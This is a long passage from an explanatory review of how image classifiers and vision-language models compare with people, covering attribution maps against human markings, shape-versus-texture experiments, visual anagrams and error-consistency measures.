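On photographs, the two methods that score segments, LIME and KernelSHAP, agreed closely. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that samples combinations of segments. Their rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists order the same items on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.90. Gradient methods, which estimate how much the output would change if a single pixel changed slightly, agreed far less. The correlation between two of them, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, was 0.001. Some of this disagreement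 may come from scoring individual pixels, since two maps can highlight the same animal and still order its thousands of pixels differently.

The result for segments is mildly reassuring about the kimono study. However, LIME and KernelSHAP both work by removing segments, so they could share the same errors. Zhang and colleagues also used a different version of SHAP, which passes scores back through the network.

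Attribution methods disagreed even when the input was small. For a network that predicted reoffending from seven facts about a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings in some cases. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of the responses the practitioners either relied on a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose. A marking study that uses one attribution method can therefore report a large gap between people and a network when another method would have produced a small one.

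### Sharpening a blurred photograph to answer a question

The parts that matter also depend on the task. In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it. People look at the floor when asked what surface a game is being played on, and at the player and racket when asked which game it is. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, gave people a blurred photograph, a question and the correct answer, and had them sharpen as few regions as possible while still making the question answerable for someone else. They collected maps of the sharpened regions for nearly 60,000 question-photograph pairs.

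A second group then answered from the partly sharpened photographs and got 78.7% right, compared with 80.0% from the originals, so the marked regions were almost always enough. Other regions would also have been enough. Das and colleagues doubted that a smallest necessary region can be defined in pixels, because people can usually still answer with a random scatter of pixels blacked out.

The researchers compared these maps with the attention weights of two kinds of model. Attention weights are numbers a network computes to set how strongly each region feeds into its next step. The models' weights correlated with people's maps at about 0.25, while different people's maps correlated with each other at 0.62. A program that predicts where people look when they have no question to answer correlated with people's maps at 0.50, and a map that marked the centre of every photograph did so at 0.46.

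So the models did worse than a blob in the middle of the picture. Many questions are about whatever is at the centre, so a map can score well just by marking it. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that did not favour the centre, the free-viewing program's score fell to −0.06 and the best model's to 0.11. The models' weights were therefore related to the question, but only weakly.

### The same maps with newer models

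Current models write whole sentences, which makes it harder to say which output an attribution should explain. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, pointed out that grammar determines many of the words in an answer, so blurring the photograph barely changes their probability. They scored only the words that depended on the photograph, then searched for a small region that made those words less likely when removed and more likely when restored. For LLaVA, an openly available model, the maps had a correlation of about −0.20 with Das and colleagues' human maps.

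*GLIMPSE* disputes the conclusion that such models rely on different regions from people. It applied several attribution methods to one model, Qwen2.5-VL, and compared each with the same collection of human maps. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.25, with the model's raw attention weights at 0.02. The paper's own method scored highest, but its correlation fell to −0.17 without a step that gives more weight to the network's later layers. The 0.25 figure comes from the best-scoring settings, so it may be somewhat inflated.

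The same paper reports a more informative test, which removes the patches that a map ranks highest and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer falls. A lower score means a larger fall. With up to 30% of patches removed, the human maps scored 0.589, the paper's own method 0.617 and the other methods between 0.72 and 0.90. People's marks identified the patches the model relied on better than any attribution computed from the model. For this model at least, the low correlations seem to be due in good part to the attribution methods.

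Sometimes a model hardly uses the photograph when answering a question about it. When Xing and colleagues completely blurred the pictures, the probability of LLaVA-1.5's original answer fell by less than 30% on 25% of the questions in one test set. For Cambrian, another model, this happened on only 3% of the questions. In such cases the model depends mostly on the wording of the question, which a map of the important parts of the photograph cannot show.

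Other recent studies use eye tracking instead of marks, which avoids self-report but records where people look, not what they use. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) trained four small captioning models on the same data and compared their attention weights with the gaze of 49 people who described the same 200 photographs. Two people's gaze maps correlated at only about 0.25 to 0.27, which served as the noise ceiling, the best score a model could be expected to reach. Models that wrote captions with an LSTM, an older design that reads and writes one word at a time, reached 81–89% of the ceiling. Those that used a transformer, the design behind most current language models, reached 47–74%.

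The LSTM models scored higher, but their attention still differed from people's. Their maps spread thinly over the whole photograph and changed less than people's gaze did when the task changed from describing the scene to saying what someone in it was paying attention to. The transformer models' maps were more sharply focused but changed more than people's gaze did.

Large models also shift their attention with the task. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared Qwen and Gemma with people who either searched photographs for an object or viewed them freely. When the object was present, Qwen's attention during search correlated at 0.21 with searchers' attention and 0.15 with free viewers'. Its attention during free viewing correlated at 0.42 with free viewers' and 0.29 with searchers'. Gemma showed the same pattern with weaker correlations. Both models'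 attention was therefore closer to that of people doing the same task, though the overlap was modest.

### ClickMe and the most accurate networks

Comparing many networks required far more human maps than a paid marking task could easily supply. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) turned the task into a game called ClickMe. A player sees a labelled photograph and paints over the parts most informative for recognising the object. The game shows a network only the painted areas, and the player scores more points the sooner the network identifies the object. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs. They mostly painted the faces of animals and the fronts of vehicles.

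The ClickMe maps closely resembled those from an earlier version of the game in which both players were human, which suggests that players marked what helps people rather than what they had learned helps a network. The researchers also flashed partly hidden photographs at other people, who had about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal. When the photographs were revealed according to the ClickMe maps, accuracy levelled off once 40% of the marked area was visible, which was 6% of the photograph's pixels. With maps of what draws people's gaze during free viewing, accuracy did not level off until the whole photograph was visible.

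Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared 84 networks with the ClickMe maps. They made each network's map from plain gradients and divided its correlation with the human map by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players. DenseNet121 matched the human maps best, at 38% of this ceiling, a correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match got worse as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, reached 22% of the ceiling.

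This result is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues inferred from three networks, and it is much stronger evidence because it comes from 84. The absolute scores deserve less confidence. Only half of the networks outperformed a control that gave every photograph the same map, the ClickMe average, which favours the centre. Plain gradients are also noisy, and if they are noisier for newer designs, the extra noise would look like falling alignment.

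Fel and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not depend on gradients. They showed photographs to 199 people and to the networks, with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible, and measured how quickly accuracy rose as more became visible. Again, the more accurate networks tended to be less like people. BagNet33 matched people most closely, but it classified only 63% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. So the trade-off between accuracy and similarity to people is probably real, at least for classifiers trained on ImageNet.

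Newer classifiers have continued the trend. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that an adversarially trained network matched the ClickMe maps best, and that more accurate networks matched them much less closely. This fits the idea that adversarial training discourages networks from relying on faint patterns that people overlook. Some of the more accurate networks relied on backgrounds and even watermarks, shortcuts much like the source credit in the horse pictures.

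### Training networks on people's marks

Fel and colleagues also tried to close the gap with a method they called harmonization. It adds to the usual loss a penalty for differences between the network's gradient map g and the human map φ:

loss = λ₁ · Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺ ‖ + label loss + λ₂ · Σ θ²

Pᵢ makes a series of smaller, blurrier copies of a map, so that the two maps must match in outline as well as in detail. The function z rescales each copy to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the plus sign keeps only the positive values, which mark the most important areas. The last term penalizes large parameters, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty.

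The effect was large. A vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, went from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human ceiling in alignment, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4%. A model can therefore align better with people without losing accuracy, and this one had aligned poorly because nothing in its original training required it to use the parts people mark.

Harmonization trains the network on gradient maps, so better gradient maps are weak evidence that the network's decisions changed. The partly hidden photographs are a better test because harmonization does not train for them. On those photographs too, the harmonized vision transformer behaved more like people than the ordinary one did. But harmonization teaches a network what people mark, and if people use context without marking it, the method trains the network to ignore something people rely on.

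Changing the training goal can bring networks closer to people without any human maps. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 networks of the same design with different mixtures of two goals: predicting the label from the picture and modelling which pictures are likely. The second goal requires a network to capture the whole image, not just the features that predict the label. Agreement with ClickMe was highest with about 30% of the weight on the second goal, and lower at both extremes.

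The design and data stayed the same, so the training goal must have caused the difference. But the best mixture depended on the measure of human-likeness, and reached about 80% for matching people's uncertainty over ambiguous pictures. There may be no single setting that makes a network human-like on every measure.

### Highlighted words and disagreement among annotators

With text, people highlight the words that justify a label, and researchers call these words a rationale. Scoring a model against a rationale works as it does for segments, but text makes it easier to see how annotators can disagree and all be right. In an invented example, three annotators label the film review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and I left smiling" as positive. Ann highlights "superb", Ben highlights "acting is superb" and Cal highlights "left smiling".

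A common measure of overlap divides the number of words that two people both marked by the number that at least one of them marked. Ann and Ben score 1/3, although they chose the same evidence and differ only in how much of the phrase they included. Ann and Cal score zero because they chose different evidence, though either choice is enough to justify the label.

The way researchers combine annotations affects how closely a model appears to match people. If they keep only the words that most annotators marked, "superb" is the only one left, and a classifier that relies on "smiling" scores zero. If they keep every word that anybody marked, the same classifier has perfect precision. Averaging causes a similar problem with images. If half the players paint a dog's face and the other half paint its tail, the average map shows both at half strength, a pattern that no individual produced.

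A noise ceiling corrects for some of this by measuring how well people match one another, but it doesn't separate disagreement about the evidence from disagreement only about how much to highlight. It also depends on the task and the measure, so the 0.62 for sharpened photographs and the 0.25 for gaze don't show that people disagree more about where to look than about what to sharpen.

Attribution methods differ even more on text than on image segments. Krishna and colleagues applied their six methods to an LSTM that sorted news sentences by topic, and compared the 11 words that each method scored highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same rank in both lists. The rankings of all the words were more similar, with correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods but only 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP.

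The network was small and old by current standards, and the comparison involved no human rationales. The comparison still shows that a single overlap score can establish little for text. The same classifier may match a rationale under LIME but not under KernelSHAP, and in the film review it may match Ann's rationale but not Cal's. Deleting words tests the classifier more directly, as does cutting the text tag out of the horse picture.

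## Experiments that alter images to find which cues are used

Researchers can also change a picture and count how often people and networks still recognise it. Unlike a marking study, this method needs neither self-reports nor attributions. In these experiments, a cue is a feature that the researcher tries to change, such as an object's shape, texture or colour. A fall in accuracy does not show that the cue mattered if the alteration also changed something else.

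Altering images can also reveal differences between people and models that don't show up when both score well on the original images. Funke and colleagues trained a network to tell drawings that contain a closed outline from drawings in which every line stays open. The network got 99.95% right, and people got 88%. People did just as well when the lines were white instead of black (91%), but changing the colour or thickness of the lines reduced the network's accuracy almost to chance.

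### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known experiment of this kind sets shape against texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) took pictures of objects from 16 everyday categories and repainted them with textures from the same 16 categories. One result has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture, 1,280 in total, and left out of the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

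Ten people saw each picture for 300 milliseconds according to the paper's main text, or 200 according to its appendix. After a burst of visual noise, they had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. Four networks classified the same pictures.

The result is a score called shape bias. With N for the number of pictures that an observer assigned to the shape's category or the texture's category,

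shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

When answers matched either the shape or the texture in an image, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These results are old, since the networks date from 2012 to 2015, but they convinced many researchers that networks recognise objects by texture and people by shape. People also found it hard to suppress their preference for shape: when Geirhos and colleagues told ten other people to ignore the shape and click the texture, the participants still leaned substantially towards shape.

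The researchers then restyled every ImageNet image to look like a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81%. Since the network's design had not changed, the earlier preference for texture must have come from the training images.

### Objections to cue conflict

Shape bias excludes answers that fit neither cue. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that a network can therefore raise its score either by getting better at shapes or by getting worse at textures. Suppose a network names the shape in 240 of the 1,200 conflict pictures, the texture in 720 and something else in 240. Its shape bias is 240/960 = 25%. If new training makes it worse at textures, it might name the shape in 240, the texture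 in 80 and something else in 880. Its shape bias would then be 240/320 = 75%, although it recognises no more shapes than before.

The four networks above are all convolutional networks (CNNs), which scan a picture with small filters. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the pictures and the procedure. One is that the borrowed texture brings colour and bits of outline with it, so a network that names the texture's category may be responding to those. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows several pictures in which this happened.

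They also object that the texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives the network more evidence for the texture's category than for the shape's. Evidence from Doshi and colleagues supports this objection. Shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks when the pictures had no texture around the object, even though the shapes were the same.

Their remaining objection is that people answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have steered them towards shape. This objection seems weaker, because people told to pick the texture used the same icons and still favoured shape, although the icons may have made their task harder.

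### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a simpler question, which is how much accuracy an observer keeps when one cue is missing. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and made five versions of each:

- the original
- a version cut into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled, which breaks up the whole object but leaves parts such as a head
- a version cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled, which breaks up the parts too ("local shape")
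- a version smoothed to remove surface detail while keeping strong edges
- a version in shades of grey

Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph. The photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by noise, and the participant then clicked one of 16 written category names or a "not clear" button.

Relative accuracy is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals. A basic ResNet-50 got 95.4% of the originals right and about 26.3% of the 6 × 6 versions, for a relative accuracy of about 28%. People got 96.9% and about 73.9% right, for a relative accuracy of about 76%.

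| | Whole shape disrupted (3 × 3) | Local shape disrupted (6 × 6) | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| Basic ResNet-50 | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| Modern ResNet-50 | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The modern ResNet-50 has the same design as the basic one but was trained with a newer recipe, which ran longer and altered the training pictures in more varied ways. Better training therefore closed much of the gap. Burgert and colleagues caution that some of these alterations, such as blanking out squares, resemble the shuffling in the test, so the newer networks may have been partly trained for it. ConvNeXtV2 is a more recent convolutional network. CLIP came closest to people on every alteration except the removal of colour, where EfficientNet, a convolutional network,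 was slightly closer.

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. Comparisons within a column of the table are more reliable than comparisons between columns, because the alterations differ in strength. By the paper's measurements, shuffling a 6 × 6 grid leaves about 18% of a picture's edge structure, while smoothing leaves about half of its texture. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from shuffling than from smoothing simply because shuffling destroys more.

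In the texture column, the basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy and people lost 2%. So this network depended on texture more than people did, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. Part of the loss may come from faint pixel patterns that networks use and people overlook, since smoothing would also remove many of those.

The two papers also distinguish shape from texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture crowded with bottles as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape. A network that responds to small shapes could choose the "texture" answer in the Geirhos experiment and also fail when Burgert and colleagues shuffle small tiles. The results are compatible if the network relies on small-scale shape and texture and makes little use of the whole object.

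### Preferring a cue and depending on it

Cue-conflict experiments measure which cue an observer follows when two cues indicate different categories. Removing a cue measures whether the observer can manage without it, and the results can be quite different. Suppose a classifier gives a category 3 points for a matching texture and 2 points for a matching shape, then picks the category with the most points. For the cat with an elephant's skin, "elephant" gets 3 and "cat" gets 2. The classifier follows texture in every such conflict, so its shape bias is zero. If we remove the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still gets 2 points and every other category gets none. The classifier therefore doesn't need texture to answer correctly, even though it always follows texture when the two cues conflict.

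People show a similar pattern with the cues reversed. They relied on shape in 96% of decisions in the conflict experiment, yet kept 97% of their accuracy when the 3 × 3 shuffle broke up the whole object. In an ordinary photograph the cues agree, and a cat's face or fur is usually enough to identify the animal.

Dependence is the more useful measure for an engineer whose camera will produce blurred or grey pictures. Preference is more useful when cues that agreed in training may conflict, as they did when Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted a source tag onto a picture of a sports car.

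The cues a network relies on also depend on its training data. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied on texture much more than those trained on everyday photographs. Many categories in satellite and aerial images, such as fields and residential areas, are defined by a repeating pattern and have no typical outline.

### Photographs that suit one network

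For most categories in their set of 800 photographs, Burgert and colleagues chose the ones that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had classified with the most confidence. They added others by hand for aeroplanes, knives and ovens, where there were too few. As a result, the basic ResNet-50 did better on the unaltered photographs (95.4%) than any other network they tested, including newer ones.

Dividing by accuracy on the originals corrects for that head start, but not for which cues the photographs contain. A photograph that makes a ResNet-50 very confident probably has plenty of the cues the network uses. This could have made the network look more robust, because enough of those cues survive the alteration, or more fragile, if the photographs are rich in the fine detail that shuffling destroys. Nobody selected photographs that people found especially easy, so the direction of the error is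 unknown.

A separate analysis avoids the problem for the network, though not for people, by using all 1,000 ImageNet categories with no selection by confidence. A ResNet-50 kept an average of 24% of its accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle and 62% after smoothing. Shuffling again reduced accuracy more than smoothing, and local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of categories. But the loss from smoothing was nearly twice as large as on the selected photographs. Some of this difference may arise because choosing among 1,000 categories is harder than choosing among 16, and the rest may be due to how the earlier photographs were selected.

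The scoring rule also affects how far people appear to be ahead. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 50%, whereas people just had to click the right name. When the researchers accepted each network's top answer instead, ConvNeXtV2's score on the 6 × 6 pictures rose from 65% to 75%, almost level with people. The basic ResNet-50 still reached only 36%, up from 28%. The stricter rule is partly justified, since people could click "not clear", but it accounts for most of the gap between people and the best convolutional network here.

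### The same pieces in a different order

Shuffling pieces of a photograph shows what happens when the arrangement of an object's parts is lost. Doshi and colleagues instead tested whether networks can use arrangement when it is the only useful cue. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces. Each set forms one animal in one order and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. They made 72 such pairs from nine kinds of animal and called them visual anagrams.

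An observer scores a point only by naming both animals in a pair correctly. The two pictures contain the same pieces, so a classifier that registers which pieces are present, but not where they are, must give both the same answer. It can be right about one of them at most, so it scores zero. Guessing at random among nine animals would succeed on about 1.2% of pairs (1/9 × 1/9). Unlike shape bias, this score cannot rise just because a network gets worse at recognizing textures.

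The 86 networks' anagram scores varied widely, even among networks that were equally good at recognising ordinary photographs. Two vision transformers of the same size scored 76% and 75% on ImageNet. The one trained on labelled pictures solved 24% of the anagrams, and the other, SigLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions, solved 78%. ResNet-50 solved 17%. Geirhos and colleagues had greatly raised shape bias by training on repainted pictures, but this training made almost no difference to the anagram score. Across all the networks, shape bias and the anagram score had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% (0.64²) of the variation in the other.

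A network might solve a pair using only the seams where two pieces meet, since the seams change with the order of the pieces. Doshi and colleagues tested this with BagNets, which use only small windows of a picture, at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. None solved more than 6% of the pairs. They also restricted which parts of the picture could exchange information in DINOv2, a transformer that learned from pictures without labels and solved 61% of the pairs. Its score fell sharply when each patch could draw only on its close neighbours, but barely changed when each patch could draw only on distant ones. This is good evidence that DINOv2 was combining information from across the picture.

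The pictures are paintings, and the networks that did best had mostly trained on much larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, so they may have done better because they had seen more paintings. This probably does not fully explain their results, because the anagram score also predicted how much a network relied on the object instead of the background in photographs (a correlation of 0.76, against 0.32 for shape bias).

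The highest-scoring networks came close to the human score, which the paper treats as an approximate baseline. This suggests that some networks can recognise a whole object from the arrangement of its parts about as well as people can, but it does not show that they do so when easier cues are available.

### Training that imitates infant vision

Another difference is that a newborn's sight is blurred, faint and nearly colourless and takes years to sharpen, while a network trains on clear photographs from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference matters. They collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and used them to degrade a network's training pictures, heavily at first and then less and less.

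The program made three changes to each picture. It blurred the picture to match the sharpness of vision at a given age. For a picture 100 pixels wide, the blur setting is 4 pixels for 20/600 vision and 0.13 pixels for normal 20/20 vision. It also split the picture into coarse and fine patterns and deleted those too faint for someone of that age to see. Finally, it mixed the colour picture with a grey copy,

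picture at age t = (1 − S) × grey + S × colour

where S rises from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult.

An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million pictures had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. With the infant schedule, one setting raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. Another raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. The highest shape bias in any setting was 0.90, which is within the range for people.

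Deleting the faint patterns produced most of the effect. In a smaller experiment, this change alone produced a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone and 0.85 for all three changes together. Lu and colleagues explain that strong patterns mostly carry an object's overall structure, while faint ones mostly carry texture. The order of the pictures also mattered, since a network that received the same degraded pictures in random order ended up with a lower shape bias.

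This shows that early exposure to poor-quality images can push a network towards relying on shape. It is weaker evidence that people acquire their preference for shape in the same way. Lu and colleagues mention children born with cataracts, who can have lasting trouble recognising arrangements after surgery, but those children missed all early vision, not just its blurry stage.

Besides cue-conflict images, the researchers used 6,874 pictures in which the parts of a scene, such as a forest or a market, together form the shape of something else, such as a guitar. The network with the strongest infant schedule named the hidden shape in 36% of them, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures named it in 14%, despite having one of the higher shape biases. Like the anagram results, this suggests that a network can have a high shape bias without recognising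 whole shapes particularly well.

### Matching the conditions for people and networks

All of these comparisons assume that people and networks had the same chance to show what they can do. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does in a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one resting on a surface. Their poor hand control hides what they know.

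Firestone recommends giving networks human limits, giving people the limits of networks, or adapting the task to each. On this view, the original cue-conflict result is about performance. Training on repainted pictures showed that ResNet-50 could learn to classify by shape, but ordinary ImageNet training did not require it to.

Funke and colleagues found that one reported difference between people and models disappeared under fairer conditions. An earlier study had cropped photographs step by step until people suddenly failed to recognise them. Between the last recognisable crop and the next smaller one, the share of correct answers fell by 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer models. The study concluded that the models lacked something essential to human vision, but it had chosen the crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose the crops by testing a network instead, the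 network's share of correct answers fell by 0.99. People and the network needed different parts of the picture, but both failed abruptly when those parts got too small.

None of the four altered-image studies meets this standard completely.

| Study | What it matched | What it left unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Same pictures and 16 categories; brief exposure for people | Silhouette icons; source pictures limited to those all four networks had recognised |
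| Burgert and colleagues | Same pictures and 16 categories; brief exposure; written category names | Photographs mostly chosen for a ResNet-50's confidence; stricter scoring for networks |
| Doshi and colleagues | Same pictures and nine categories | Longer exposure (750 milliseconds); icons; different ways of obtaining an answer from different networks |
| Lu and colleagues | Same cue-conflict pictures as in earlier human tests | Human results taken from other studies |

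Burgert and colleagues come closest to matching the procedure, but their choice of photographs is the most serious mismatch of the four. For the hidden-shape test, Lu and colleagues write in their results section that large multimodal models such as GPT-4o, now long superseded, were told to find the hidden shape, but the prompt printed in the methods section only asks for the best of 1,000 ImageNet labels. A model that answers with the scene has followed that prompt correctly, so its low score is weak evidence about whether it could have found the shape.

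Showing people each image only briefly is meant to make the comparison fairer. These networks process a picture in a single pass, and a glance followed by noise leaves people little time to do more than that. The 76% therefore measures only what people can recognise at a glance. With unlimited time, they could probably piece many of the shuffled photographs back together.

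## Comparing mistakes and judgements of similarity

People and CLIP both kept 76% of their accuracy when researchers cut photographs into small squares and shuffled the squares. Comparing their mistakes would show whether they failed on the same photographs. Similarity judgements can reveal differences even between observers who label every picture correctly.

### Failing on the same pictures

The simplest comparison is the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong. Accurate observers will agree often by this measure even if their mistakes are unrelated, because both are usually right. Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), corrects for this:

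error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two observers each label 90 of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pictures and both to be wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so expected agreement is 0.82. If they are in fact both right on 84 pictures and both wrong on 4, observed agreement is 0.88, and error consistency is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33. A score of 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same pictures, and a score of 0 would mean that they shared no more mistakes than expected by chance.

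Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret error consistency more intuitively, as a rate of copying between two equally accurate observers. It equals the share of answers that one observer would have to copy from the other to produce the same agreement, if it answered the rest independently. The two observers above agree as much as if one had copied a third of the other's successes and failures.

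This reading does not hold when accuracies differ. Suppose a person gets 90% right and a model 60%. Even if the model fails on every picture the person gets wrong, they agree on only 70% of pictures. The agreement expected by chance is 0.58, so error consistency cannot exceed 0.12/0.42 ≈ 0.29. If one observer makes no mistakes and the other makes some, the score is always zero. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing pictures that people get right about half the time, so that a model does not seem less human merely because it is more accurate.

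Error consistency is also noisy. In simulations with 400 pictures, Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and models in a widely used benchmark of distorted photographs. They also calculated intervals for that benchmark, which has 52 models and usually four to six people for each type of distortion. The gap between people and models remained, but many differences between models were not statistically significant. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compares a model with the share of ten observers who got each picture right, so the score depends less on any one person.

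People do not all make the same mistakes either. Chang Ortega and colleagues report an error consistency of about 0.39 between people on distorted photographs, so a model with a score of 0.3 would be much closer to people than a reader might think from the score alone.

### Making the same wrong guess

Error consistency ignores which wrong label an observer gives. If a person mistakes a blurred cat for a dog and a network calls it a bicycle, the score counts this as agreement. Misclassification agreement measures how often two observers give the same wrong label on the pictures they both got wrong. It corrects for chance with the same formula as error consistency.

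Suppose two observers misclassify the same 20 pictures of cats, and each calls ten of them dogs and ten bears. By chance, their labels would match on half of the pictures (0.5 × 0.5 for "dog" plus 0.5 × 0.5 for "bear"). If their labels match on 16 of the 20, misclassification agreement is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) found that when they severely reduced the contrast of photographs, people failed on largely the same ones but rarely gave the same wrong label. Very low contrast seems to make particular pictures unrecognisable without making them look like anything else. When the pictures instead had moderate random noise, people who failed on the same one often mistook it for the same thing.

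### Mistakes at different levels of difficulty

Both measures need pictures that people sometimes get wrong, so researchers distort them. But a blur setting and a contrast setting have no common unit, and a distortion that is mild for people may be severe for a network. Xu and colleagues put 65 distortion conditions on a single scale based on how much each one hurt human accuracy. They first converted each accuracy a to ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%, and then calculated

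difficulty score = (average for distorted pictures − average for clear pictures) / standard deviation for clear pictures

For example, suppose people get 90% of clear pictures right, which converts to about 2.2, and the standard deviation is 0.3. A distortion that lowers everyone's accuracy to 50%, which converts to 0, scores (0 − 2.2) / 0.3 ≈ −7.3.

The scores fell into four groups. Pictures in the first group were clear or nearly so. People did no better than guessing on the last group, so Xu and colleagues left it out when they compared models. The two middle groups, with moderate and severe distortions, were the informative ones. People's patterns of mistakes depended much more on difficulty than on the type of distortion, which supports grouping the conditions this way.

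The study compared 31 models with people. For each model, it averaged error consistency and misclassification agreement with people and divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model's mistakes resembled a person's as much as another person's did.

Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, were the most consistently human-like. Under moderate distortion, both they and convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers. Under severe distortion, vision transformers were about as human-like as vision-language models, and convolutional networks were less so. The paper's introduction swaps convolutional networks and vision transformers, but its abstract, statistical tests and discussion support the order given here.

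Under severe blur and severe noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero. Unequal accuracy could explain part of this, since it limits how high the score can go. It probably does not explain all of it, because the networks also had very low misclassification agreement with people under every severe distortion, and that measure uses only pictures that both the network and the person got wrong.

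No model's overall ratio reached the level of agreement between people. Several models came close on misclassification agreement under moderate distortion, so some things that mislead people also mislead models. But for almost every model, one person's mistakes predicted another person's better than the model's mistakes did.

The ranking of model families is more reliable than the ranking of individual models because each family pools at least nine models. However, all the models were compared with the same small human sample, which had four people per condition. The study also counts EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the vision transformers, so the family names are not quite accurate.

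Why the vision-language models lead is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge from language steers these models towards human-like confusions. But vision-language models usually also train on far more pictures than ImageNet contains, and *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) cites earlier evidence that networks trained on more data make somewhat more human-like errors. Xu and colleagues did not separate the effect of language from that of data.

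### Picking the odd one out

In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The choice shows which pair the person considers most similar. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example with pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat. Lampinen and Greff attribute the models' choice to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

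A model can take this test without understanding the instructions. Researchers feed it the three pictures and compare the lists of numbers it computes for them. To measure how similar two pictures are, they usually multiply the corresponding numbers in the two lists and add up the products. The picture outside the most similar pair counts as the model's choice.

To find out how strongly the model favours each choice, researchers raise e to the power of each similarity and divide by the total. With invented similarities, the calculation looks like this:

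| Pair | Similarity | Odd one out if this pair is most similar | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and starfish | 3 | Cat | 67% |
| Fox and cat | 2 | Starfish | 24% |
| Cat and starfish | 1 | Fox | 9% |

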